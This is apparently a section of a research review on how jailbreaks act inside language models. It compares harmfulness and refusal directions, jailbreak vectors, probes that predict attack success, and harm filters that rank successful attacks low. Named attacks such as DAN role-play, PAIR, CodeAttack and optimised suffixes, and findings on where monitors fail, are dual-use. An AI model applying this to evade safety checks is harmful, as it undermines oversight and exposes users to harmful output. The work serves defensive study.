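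At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful instructions that the model had answered resembled other harmful instructions, so the grouping followed harmfulness. But at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens, they resembled harmless instructions that the model had answered, so the grouping followed refusal. This fits an observation that prompted the study: models refuse harmful instructions much less often without the formatting tokens between those two positions.

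Zhao and colleagues took a difference of means at the earlier position and called it the harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was about 0.1, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so low similarity alone doesn't show that the two directions have different functions.

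The researchers therefore devised a test in which the model would use one word to recognise harm and another to refuse. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless instruction, such as a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". They concluded that the refusal direction triggers refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm.

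The test is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harmfulness unchanged. "No" is the right answer for a harmless instruction, but it is also the sort of word that a refusal direction would promote. In the conference slides by Zhao and colleagues, the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No" for a request to make a bomb. That can hardly mean that the model now judged bomb-making harmless, so "No" under this intervention doesn't show how the model judged the request. In a reply to a reader of their post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers described the direction's name as mainly functional and suggested that the direction may simply elicit words of refusal.

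On jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low overall, while the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of the prompts. The claim in the paper's abstract is suitably limited to "certain" jailbreaks, which reduce refusal without reversing the internal signal of harm. That signal also largely persisted after models were fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions.

### Suppressed harm signals

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) give the main evidence for the other possibility, that a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless to the model. They tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 352 harmful prompts and 26 types of jailbreak, including role-play, restrictions on the style of the answer, and optimised strings of apparent nonsense. For each effective type, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average change in activations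 from adding the jailbreak to a harmful request.

The vectors for quite different attacks pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 in the four models that were easier to jailbreak. In three of those four, the vectors also pointed away from a separately computed harmfulness direction. When Ball and colleagues subtracted a vector made from one type of attack while the model processed another, the second attack usually failed. They then removed the harmfulness component from each vector and repeated the test. The table gives the share of previously successful attacks that still worked after each kind of subtraction.

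| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without the harmfulness component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3% | 0.0% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.3% | 2.5% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.2% | 14.1% | 35.4% |

A random vector stops some attacks just by adding noise, so it is a fairer baseline than 100 percent. Relative to that baseline, the harmfulness component accounts for 40 to 73 percent of the vectors' effect in six of the models and 3 percent in MPT 7B. The last two Llama models have the same average and standard deviation in the final column, so one entry may be a copying error. Ball and colleagues reasonably conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central mechanism in most of these models but not the only one.

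Even that may be too strong. Subtracting a vector that points away from harmfulness adds some harmfulness, which the researchers show makes a model refuse innocent questions. The attacks could therefore have failed because the intervention made the model refuse more in general, not because it undid the wrapper's effect. Subtracting the vectors also lowered Qwen's score on a test of general knowledge by 16 points, which suggests that the intervention affects more than how the model handles harmful requests.

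Their harmfulness direction also may not measure harmfulness. They computed it at the end of the instruction and validated it by showing that it induces refusal, but the refusal direction would pass the same check. Activations near this point may encode the decision to refuse, so they repeated the analysis with an average over all the instruction's tokens. The suppression remained but was weaker in every model except MPT 7B. Some of the apparent loss of harmfulness may therefore have been a loss of refusal.

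Attacks that lowered the harmfulness signal more did not tend to succeed more often. Asking for the answer as a poem lowered the signal more than most other attacks did, but it worked on only 30 percent of requests to Qwen. One role-play attack lowered it much less and worked on 96 percent.

Evidence about the refusal signal is less ambiguous, but narrow. Arditi and colleagues appended one optimised suffix to 128 harmful instructions given to a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The suffix lowered the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that normally contribute most to that direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) found that suffix attacks developed on one model transfer better to others when they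 push activations further from the refusal direction.

### Harm signals that don't produce a refusal

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, argue that many jailbreaks leave the harm signal in place. They describe a "recognition–enforcement gap" in which the middle layers carry information about harm, but later layers override it as the model settles on a helpful answer. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a probe at every layer on the last token of the prompt, then altered harmful prompts by inserting words, adding text before or after the request, or recasting the request as role-play.

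The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99 percent accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, when attack text came before the request, the probes could still detect harm in the early layers but much less so in the deep ones. Attack text placed after the request mainly disrupted the middle layers.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far each attack moved the activations. For each layer, they took the cosine similarity between the activations for the altered prompt and a reference prompt, subtracted it from 1, and averaged the results over all layers. A value of 0 means the activations point the same way in every layer.

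| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | Distance from the original harmful prompt | Distance from a matched harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the request | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Inserted words | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Changed meaning or framing | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Text after the request | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Every attack left the prompt closer to its harmful original, and the ordering was the same in Llama-3.1-8B. For attacks that changed the framing, similarity to the original stayed steady through the middle layers, then fell below 0.6 after layer 25 of 28. The researchers interpret this late drop as the override.

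These numbers don't establish that the model had recognised anything. An altered prompt shares much of its wording with the original, so it should lie closer to the original than to a different, harmless prompt. The late drop would also appear in any model about to begin its answer with different words.

The probes' training data is a bigger problem. Their 1,000 harmful examples came from captions of explicit images, and their 1,000 harmless ones were descriptions of scenes at home. A probe can do well on such data by detecting sexual content, which is a small part of what models refuse. In Qwen3-4B the probes already worked at the first layer, where a model has done little beyond combining nearby words, which also suggests that they relied heavily on vocabulary. Liu and colleagues matched the structure of the two sets to limit this effect, and they explicitly don't claim that the model uses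 the features their probes detect.

### Both accounts can be true

The two accounts are compatible if different jailbreaks work in different ways. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a training method that ties harmfulness and refusal together, measured both signals under three attacks and found a different pattern for each.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
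|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play persona (DAN) | Intact | Suppressed | Strong |
| Automated rewriting of the request (PAIR) | Reversed | Active | Strong |
| Request disguised as code (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The role-play attack fits the account of an unenforced signal, and the code attack fits the account of a suppressed one. The rewriting attack fits neither very well, because it worked even though the refusal signal was active before the model began to answer. In two of the attacks, both signals became strong while the model was writing its harmful answer. According to *HARC*, this was too late because the prompt had already committed the model to complying.

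Researchers also disagree partly because they examine different layers. Ball and colleagues used a middle layer, while Liu and colleagues compared all layers and found attacks that early probes caught and late probes missed. For those attacks, a study of only the early layers and a study of only the late layers would reach opposite conclusions about whether the model had detected the harm.

It is unknown how common each pattern is, because the studies used attacks chosen in advance, and mostly models with no more than 14 billion parameters. Better-defended models are harder to study this way because there are fewer failures to examine. For example, Ball and colleagues had between 37 and 50 successful attacks for each of their three Llama models, from two or three types of attack. They didn't test attacks spread over several turns, which they think may work differently. Arditi and colleagues,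 whose largest models had about 70 billion parameters, warn that their result may not hold for proprietary or future models.

### From signals to components

When a signal drops during a jailbreak, some part of the model must be behaving differently. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to connect the signal to the parts responsible, using five models and seven attacks. They first train probes to separate safe from harmful prompts at each layer, and check whether the probes classify jailbreak prompts as safe. They then look for the model's "circuit", here meaning the attention heads and MLP layers that contribute most to refusing or complying.

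To find it, they translate each probe's direction into vocabulary. A language model ends its computation by comparing the final activation vector with a stored vector for every token, which gives each token a raw score called a *logit*. Comparing a probe's direction with the same stored vectors shows which token lies furthest towards "safe" and which furthest towards "harmful", typically an agreeing word like "Sure" and a refusing word like "Sorry". Each component then gets a refusal score:

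refusal score = (its contribution to the refusing word's logit) − (its contribution to the agreeing word's logit)

A component that adds 2.0 to the logit of "Sorry" and 0.5 to that of "Sure" would score 1.5. The researchers average each component's scores over many harmful prompts, rank the components, and keep those above the largest gap in scores. They then track the probe's output and the chosen components at each token of the answer, since a model may refuse at first and comply later.

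He and colleagues found that, across the models and attacks they tested, jailbreaks weaken the components that promote refusal and strengthen those that promote agreement. They also found that the model's activations move towards the region of safe prompts, and that this shift correlates strongly and consistently with the changes in the components.

Some of that correlation is built into the method, because *JailbreakScope* selects components using words derived from the probe's own direction. If those components write less towards refusal, the activations they add to will tend to move towards the probe's safe side. The refusal score is also calculated from recorded activations, so it measures a component's direct contribution, not how the model would behave if that component changed. *JailbreakScope* is still useful because it narrows a change in a vector of thousands of numbers to a short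 list of components that researchers could then test by intervention.

### A readable signal may not be a usable one

Such interventions can give surprising results. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied an attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B in which the attacker supplies the start of the model's answer. During the attack, a monitor that read the model's internal harm signal flagged every harmful prompt and no harmless ones. If the attack worked because the model failed to act on this signal, strengthening the signal should restore refusals of harmful requests without causing refusals of harmless ones.

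Adding the harm direction did not restore refusal selectively. The researchers tried many layers and strengths, and the best settings restored refusal on 71 to 83 percent of harmful requests but also made the model refuse 40 to 50 percent of harmless ones. A probe could use the direction to tell the two kinds of request apart almost perfectly, but adding it pushed the model towards refusal in general. In a case like this, the phrase "knows but doesn't act" is a better description of the probe's accuracy than of the model.

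Tailoring the change to each prompt may work better. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing language models, summarizes the paper *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success* in *Jailbreaks Causally Suppress Refusal Representations*. For each successful jailbreak, the paper's method, LOCA, looks for a small set of changes at particular tokens that makes the model refuse again. The changes it found in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B suggest that some jailbreaks suppress the concepts of harm or refusal, while others strengthen concepts that make a harmless continuation seem natural.

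Explaining individual jailbreaks avoids a weakness of averages, which can describe a typical jailbreak that resembles no actual one. But when a change restores a refusal, this shows only that the change was sufficient to cause it. Researchers can make a model refuse almost anything, as the yoga example shows, so the strength of the explanation depends heavily on how small the change is.

### How much the output probabilities reveal

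Some of what these studies recover from activations is also visible in the logits from which the model picks each word. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against a multi-turn attack, an optimised suffix and a nested-fiction template, with 60 harmful prompts for each of the 12 combinations. At each step t of the answer they computed

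S(t) = (mean logit of compliance words) − (mean logit of refusal words)

from fixed lists containing entries such as "Sure" and "I can't". A positive value means that compliance leads, even if the word that the model actually writes is in neither list.

Failed jailbreaks tended to switch to refusal early. In one example, Mistral began to favour refusal over compliance at the fifth token of its answer in a failed attack, but only at the 42nd when a different attack on the same question succeeded. Across all 720 answers, 40.0 percent of failed attacks began by favouring compliance but favoured refusal on average during the answer, compared with 7.7 percent of successful ones. This pattern resembles the late recovery in *HARC*, but was observed without access to activations.

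Attacks with similar success rates could also produce different internal states. The fiction template worked on 55.0 percent of prompts for Llama and 58.3 percent for Qwen. Park and colleagues placed the successful answers on a scale where 0 is the average for all harmful requests under that attack and 1 is the average for harmless requests in the same template. During the answer, Llama's successes scored 0.84 and Qwen's scored 0.31, so Llama's looked much more like ordinary compliance.

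S(t) only partly matches the models' internal signals. The researchers compared it with the activations' position along a refusal direction over the first five steps, and the correlation had the expected sign in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and attack. The correlation was strong (at least 0.70 in size) for all three attacks on Llama, no more than 0.50 for Mistral and Gemma, and reversed for two attacks on Qwen. The word lists worked worst on Qwen, which may partly explain why the Qwen and Llama results differ.

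Attack wrappers also affect the logits when the request inside is harmless. A rule that stopped any answer in which the logits hadn't come to favor refusal within five tokens wrongly stopped 46 percent of harmless requests placed in attack wrappers. The timing of the shift toward refusal predicted which attacks succeed with an AUROC of 0.784, only slightly above the 0.748 of a simple keyword check.

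Evaluators can obtain logits more easily than activations, but Park and colleagues need the logits for every word on their lists at every step. An interface might provide only the 20 most likely tokens, and those weren't enough.

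## Experiments comparing probes with output judges

Two research groups compared internal scores with text-based ones in 2026. One group used activations recorded before the model began its response to predict which requests it would answer harmfully, with an AUROC of 0.98. The other found that successful jailbreaks scored lower than failed ones on an internal measure of harmfulness. Both results can be right despite the apparent conflict, because the groups trained their internal scores on different labels and tested them on different prompts.

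### Recognising harmful requests

Probes are good at telling harmful from harmless content. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers, on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the probes' F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. The probes scored 99 percent on WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreak prompts, and 83 and 84 percent on two other datasets. They have less than 0.2 percent as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B.

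That study used a single model. *Do all LLMs know when they're being harmful?* (Khatri and Chan, 2026) is a follow-up reproducibility study across model families. According to Li and colleagues, it tests how well probes classify harmful prompts and how consistent the extraction is. Such a study can show whether the signal is specific to one model, but not whether a probe predicts what a model will answer.

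High scores on one dataset can also come from surface features of the text. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) put harmful prompts into simple text encodings and left the harmless ones in plain English. Their internal score separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89, but a measure of how evenly a text uses different characters, which needs no language model, reached at least 0.997. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, the internal score's AUROC fell to about 0.5.

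*False Sense of Security* (2025) attributes probes' failures on unfamiliar data to superficial patterns. In the activations of three models, malicious prompts clustered with cleaned versions of the same prompts, even though the meanings differed. Yet the same models classified the prompts very accurately when asked whether each one was safe. Asking a model requires no access to its activations, so it is one of the baselines that a probe for harmful requests should beat.

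### How the baseline changes the result

Li and colleagues compared probes with text-based baselines in 60 cases, each a combination of scenario, model and random seed. Fifty cases used four open chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the other ten used two base models, which had no chat training. The probes' AUROC was only 0.027 higher on average. The probe did better in 25 cases, the baseline did better in 22, and they tied in 13, but the results differed greatly between scenarios.

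| Scenario | Average advantage of the probe | Wins, ties and losses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request framed as a test or as casual use | +0.385 | 12, 0, 0 | Very weak baseline |
| Jailbreak template around the request | +0.003 | 2, 9, 1 | Only one outcome class |
| Change of conversational persona | +0.204 | 11, 1, 0 | Length of the answer predicts the label |
| Repeated pressure to agree with the user | −0.241 | 0, 0, 12 | Judges disagree about the labels |
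| Request that mixes languages | −0.217 | 0, 3, 9 | Probes score near chance |

The large lead in the top row comes from a poor baseline, a set of 16 text patterns typical of refusals. On the chat models, its AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.49, worse than guessing. Li and colleagues then compared the probes with proper safety judges, using the highest score from three judges for each item. They had trained the probes to recognise harmful requests and tested them on two sets of labels, one for the request and one for the model's answer.

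| What was scored, and by what | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Harmful requests, pooled judges | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Harmful answers, probe | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Harmful answers, pooled judges | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The probes were better than the pooled judges at recognising harmful requests but no better at identifying harmful answers. Much of the lead on requests comes from Gemma, where the pooled judges did badly, and without Gemma it shrinks to 0.03. Against the best single judge for each task, the probes led by 0.018 on requests and trailed by 0.010 on answers. These differences are too small to mean much, especially because Li and colleagues chose both the judge and the probe design after seeing the results.

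The comparison on answers was also uneven because the judges read the model's answer, while the probe had only the prompt. The labels came from another automated judge, Llama Guard 3, rather than from people. The judges' score of 0.84 therefore measures how well they agree with Llama Guard, and a more accurate judge would lose marks wherever it correctly disagreed. This means the near tie does not clearly favour the probe, even though the probe had less information.

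In the persona scenario, the length of Llama's answer predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe. The probe beat answer length only on Mistral, by 0.025. The baseline won every comparison under repeated pressure, but this result is also hard to interpret because Llama Guard and two larger judges often disagreed about which answers were unsafe.

The failure on mixed-language prompts looks more solid. The probes' scores stayed close to 0.5 on all four chat models, and retraining them on ten languages lowered the average by 0.006. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave much the same result. An evaluator who relied on these probes would learn almost nothing about such prompts.

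Li and colleagues also document several errors that had made probes look better than they were. A probe on Qwen3-8B appeared to lead a judge with 72 billion parameters by 0.818 because the researchers had read the judge's scores in reverse; the corrected lead was 0.030. A loading error had also put placeholder text in the training data, which let a probe reach a perfect AUROC by detecting the placeholders. Li and colleagues could also reverse the rankings of all the probes they attacked by changing activations directly.

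The comparison covers 60 cases, but its jailbreak scenario could not test whether a probe on the model's activations predicts jailbreak success. The scenario used 200 requests in one style of attack template, and all the model's answers had the same outcome label, so AUROC was undefined. The +0.003 advantage in the table comes from a different set of labels.

### Predicting the answer before the model writes it

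Li and colleagues later ran a separate experiment to fix two flaws in their main comparison. Item numbers in some of the test prompts had correlated with the labels, and the same requests had appeared in both training and test data. This time they gave every prompt the same item number and kept all copies of each request in the same set, either training or test.

They also changed the probe's task to predicting whether the model would give a harmful answer. For each prompt, they recorded the activations at the last token, in a layer chosen in advance, and then let the model answer. They labelled the answer harmful if at least three of four judges called it unsafe, and fitted a logistic regression to predict that label from the activations alone.

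| Model | Harmful answers, of about 1,000 | AUROC on all requests (95% interval) | AUROC on the 500 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 0.983 (0.967–0.995) | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 0.889 (0.807–0.947) | 0.850 |
| Mistral-7B | 174 | 0.899 (0.859–0.932) | 0.810 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 0.938 (0.904–0.966) | 0.898 |

The last column is the more informative one, because harmless requests make the task easier. Suppose that all 49 of Llama's harmful answers were to harmful requests. That leaves 951 requests with safe answers, of which 451 were harmful and 500 harmless. A score that recognised harmful requests perfectly, but contained no information about which of them Llama would answer, would rank each of the 49 above all 500 harmless requests and above half of the other 451. Its AUROC would be

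(500 + 0.5 × 451)/951 = 0.76

A score that ranked the answered requests below most of the refused ones, with an AUROC of 0.22 among harmful requests, would still reach 0.63 overall. This effect probably explains much of the harmfulness probes' 0.83 on answers in the main comparison. It can't explain the new probe's 0.973, which was calculated using only harmful requests.

So Llama's activations contain information about whether it will answer a harmful request, and a probe can detect it in advance. It is less clear how far this result extends. The prompts framed requests as tests or as casual use, and none were jailbreaks. On the same requests without the usual chat format, the AUROC fell to 0.808 for Llama and 0.721 for Gemma, although the models' answers also changed.

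The results for this probe also don't include a text-based score on the same labels, so they don't show that activations predict answers better than the wording of the prompt does. Internal monitors haven't always outperformed behaviour when researchers have compared the two. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares them at the same false alarm rate and reports no advantage for the monitors.

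Predicting how a model will answer helps mainly when there are too many prompts to generate and read every answer, since an evaluator can usually just let the model answer. In one timing test, processing the prompt alone took about 1.2 percent of the time needed to generate an answer and judge it. In a separate simulation with their earlier probes, Li and colleagues sent only 35 percent of items to the judges and kept 99 percent of the judges' AUROC, though they chose the cut-off for sending items using the same data they tested it on.

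Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use probes for this kind of low-compute screening as a safeguard in their products, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*. Such screening could also help evaluators find rare failures among millions of candidate prompts, but only if the probe ranks successful attacks near the top.

### A harmfulness score that ranks jailbreaks backwards

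Luo and colleagues tested this with jailbreaks. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals from JailbreakBench and wrote each one twice, once plainly and once inside a wrapper. They used five types of wrapper, including role-play and false claims of authority. Each type was applied to equal numbers of harmful and harmless goals, so the label couldn't be predicted from the wrapper. Llama-3.1-8B answered all 400 prompts, and Llama Guard 3 labelled its answers.

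Their internal score is based on attention. They insert three learned vectors into the system part of the prompt, which stays in the same place whatever the user writes, and record how strongly 20 of the model's attention heads attend from the prompt's last token to these vectors. A classifier built from decision trees, trained on 2,000 harmful and harmless prompts from another dataset, converts these measurements into a harmfulness score. The model writes its answers without the inserted vectors.

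Wrapping the harmful requests raised the share that got a harmful answer from 5 to 27 percent. It also lowered the harmfulness score's AUROC for recognising harmful requests from 0.936 to 0.803. When each successful attack among the 100 wrapped harmful requests was paired with each failed one, the successful attack had the higher score in only about 22 percent of pairs (AUROC 0.220, 95 percent interval 0.109 to 0.343).

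This kind of reversal could arise if a model refuses requests because it represents them as harmful. The requests it answers would then tend to have weaker harm signals, either because of a wrapper or because the requests were mild. The plain requests fit this explanation, since those that got harmful answers also had low scores (AUROC 0.128), though there were only five of them. A wrapper that suppresses the harm signal would strengthen the pattern.

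Luo and colleagues checked several other explanations. Four other internal scores, including one that inserts nothing into the prompt, had AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248 for predicting success. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted only 14 of the 27 successes, yet the AUROC was still low, at 0.220. Llama Guard, reading only the prompt, scored 0.507, which is about chance.

Part of the reversal comes from differences between wrappers. Three of the five types produced only two successes each, so 21 of the 27 came from the other two. A type of wrapper that lowers harmfulness scores and often succeeds will make the score look reversed, even if the score doesn't predict success among prompts of that type. After adjusting for this, Luo and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.333 (0.236 to 0.444), which is still a reversal, but a weaker one.

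The evidence from other models and attacks varies in strength. When the researchers computed a separate score for each model, the AUROC was 0.078 for Qwen, on which only ten attacks succeeded, and 0.470 for Mistral, which answered 68 percent of the harmful requests even without an attack. They also ran seven stronger attacks on Llama, including optimised suffixes and automated rewriting, and used two judges to label the answers. Of the 14 resulting AUROCs, six were clearly below 0.5 and none was clearly above it.

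Pooling all these results with those from the three models gave 0.313 (0.212 to 0.422). But the experiments shared so many goals that Luo and colleagues estimated they were equivalent to about two and a half independent results. The evidence is enough to conclude that a harmfulness score can't replace a prediction of jailbreak success. Showing that the score is usually inversely related to success would take more models and more successful attacks.

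### What the reversal does to a filter

A developer could use this score to block prompts, with the threshold set to block 5 percent of harmless ones. In Luo and colleagues' test, this filter blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks and 4 of the 27 successful ones. Of the 65 attacks it did not block, 23 were successful. The last line of the table shows the results with the threshold set to block 10 percent of harmless prompts.

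| Intended false positive rate | Failed attacks admitted | Successful attacks admitted | Share of admitted attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73 | 27 | 27% |
| 5% | 42 | 23 | 35% |
| 10% | 14 | 19 | 58% |

The filter reduces harm by cutting the number of successful attacks from 27 to 23 and then to 19. At the 5 percent setting, it stops about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as a filter that blocks prompts at random and wrongly stops as many harmless ones. However, it is poor at picking out the attacks that would succeed. Blocking 35 of the 100 attacks at random would stop nine or ten of the successful ones, about five more than this filter stops.

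The rising share in the last column should be read with caution because the table includes only harmful requests. When Luo and colleagues added an equal number of wrapped harmless prompts, the filter's excess over random blocking at the 5 percent setting shrank from 8.4 percentage points to 0.7. A company tracking its overall rate of harmful answers might hardly notice the problem, but an evaluator using the score to choose which attacks to examine closely would notice it much more, since the highest-scoring attacks would mostly be failures.

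### Training on outcomes instead

The same measurements contained the information that the harmfulness score lacked. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on them to predict attack success directly, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on wrapped requests whose goals it hadn't seen in training. A filter using the new classifier's score and admitting the same share of prompts as before would let through a successful attack about 6 percent of the time, instead of 35 percent.

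The classifier seems to learn more than which wrappers work. It scored 0.156 higher than a baseline that used the success rate of each type of wrapper, and it still reached 0.875 (0.800 to 0.939) when the researchers left one type out of the training data and tested on it. On WildJailbreak, whose attacks are more varied, it reached 0.725, compared with 0.651 for the best text-based baseline, a classifier that uses the words of the prompt. The paired difference was small but probably real, with a 95 percent interval of 0.016 to 0.139.

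This is some of the best evidence that activations predict an attack's success better than the prompt's wording does, but the result depends on the judge. With Qwen3-14B's stricter labels, the AUROC on the wrapped requests fell from 0.930 to 0.883, and there were too few successes to tell whether the classifier had learned anything beyond each wrapper's success rate. No person checked the labels, and neither baseline used the model's answer.

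Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested a larger variety of attacks in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* and got a less encouraging result. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, producing a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts. They ran these on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and labelled the answers with HarmBench's classifier. The typical method succeeded on 2 to 26 percent of requests, depending on the model, but the best one succeeded on over 90 percent for Ministral 8B. They then trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict success, using equal numbers of successes and failures.

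When training and test data included the same attack methods, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time on three of the models and at least 70 percent on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn. The probes' accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70 percent and often worse than guessing. Only Ministral, which they describe as having had no safety fine-tuning, was a consistent exception.

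A probe's accuracy can fall below chance even if its ranking survives. A new wrapper can shift all of the probe's scores up or down, so that a threshold set on familiar attacks puts almost everything in one class. Luo and colleagues saw a milder version of this with their harmfulness score. On WildJailbreak, its AUROC for recognising harmful requests fell from 0.985 to 0.850, but its F1 score at the original threshold fell further, from 0.925 to 0.559. Moving the threshold recovered part of the loss. The probe failures that Kirch and colleagues reported may therefore overstate how much information the probes had lost, but someone who used the probes on a new attack would still have made the errors.

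### Reconciling the results

The next table compares the main results. Each result measures how well a score predicts whether the model gives a harmful answer, even if the researchers trained the score to recognise something else. The figures are AUROCs unless marked otherwise.

| Study | Trained to recognise | Tested on | Internal score | Text-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Harmful requests | Harmful and harmless requests, no jailbreaks | 0.83 | 0.84 (judges reading the answer) |
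| Li and colleagues, Llama | Harmful answers | New requests in familiar framings | 0.983 | None reported |
| Luo and colleagues | Harmful requests | Wrapped harmful requests | 0.220 | 0.507 (Llama Guard reading the prompt) |
| Luo and colleagues | Harmful answers | New goals in familiar wrappers | 0.930 | 0.774 (success rate of each wrapper type) |
| Luo and colleagues | Harmful answers | WildJailbreak | 0.725 | 0.651 (words of the prompt) |
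| Kirch and colleagues | Harmful answers | New attack methods | Accuracy typically under 70% | None reported |

Scores trained to recognise harmful requests did fairly well in Li and colleagues' study and very badly in Luo and colleagues', mainly because the test cases differed. Li and colleagues included harmless requests, which almost any harmfulness score can rank lowest. Luo and colleagues compared harmful requests only with each other, so recognising harm didn't improve a score's results. Both groups got much better results when they trained on outcomes.

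The choice of comparison matters as much. The same family of probes scored 0.385 higher than a list of refusal phrases and 0.010 lower than the best judge. Text-based methods also differ in their inputs. A classifier that reads only the prompt is an equal comparison for the probe, but a judge that reads the answer has access to what the probe is meant to predict.

The remaining differences mostly reflect how unfamiliar the attacks were. Luo and colleagues' classifier did well on a type of wrapper it hadn't seen, but all five of their types were passages of text that gave the model a reason or a cue to comply. Kirch and colleagues' attack methods ranged from disguised spelling to long series of example conversations, so a method left out of training was a much harder test. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. Luo and colleagues don't claim that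 their classifier would transfer to very different attacks.

The most serious problem with using these probes in safety testing is that training one for a new kind of attack requires running the attack many times and having a person or an automated judge assess the answers. By then the evaluator already knows the attack success rate. The probe can still speed up the search for further examples, but the evaluator learns little from it about the model's resistance to attacks that nobody has tried.

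### Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and neurons

Some of these failures might come from how researchers read the activations. Most probes are linear, so they find only information that lies along a single direction. Luo and colleagues compared three kinds of classifier on the same measurements. All three recognised harmful prompts with an AUROC of about 0.98 on familiar data, but the average AUROC across the altered datasets fell to 0.55 for logistic regression, 0.64 for another linear method and 0.75 for decision trees.

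Kirch and colleagues also found advantages for non-linear probes. They trained each probe on one layer and tested it on the others. For Ministral, a small neural network exceeded 80 percent accuracy on 33 percent of these layer pairs, compared with 17 percent for a linear probe. Interventions based on the non-linear probes also worked better. Changing activations to raise a probe's predicted chance of success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and changing them to lower it reduced that rate about as much as safety fine-tuning did. The features these probes detect therefore seem to affect the model's behaviour, even though no kind of probe transferred reliably to new attacks.

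A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. If so, people might be able to tell why a classifier built on features made a decision, which they can't do with an ordinary probe. In 2024, Anthropic researchers compared such classifiers with probes on raw activations for detecting harmful prompts about bioweapons. They reported on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that features could be competitive, but that raw activations were a strong baseline and might be preferable when accuracy mattered most.

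Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results in 2025 from using sparse autoencoders for practical tasks. By December, the team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models and turned to more immediate problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has since made a similar change, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning.

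Other researchers have gone back to the model's own *neurons*, the individual units of the MLP layers. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activations, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires. Researchers had largely stopped studying neurons one at a time because a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do, and don't require training a second network.

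Neurons may also seem to mix unrelated concepts partly because researchers looked only at what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also studied what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics share only the name "John", which the neuron contributes in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

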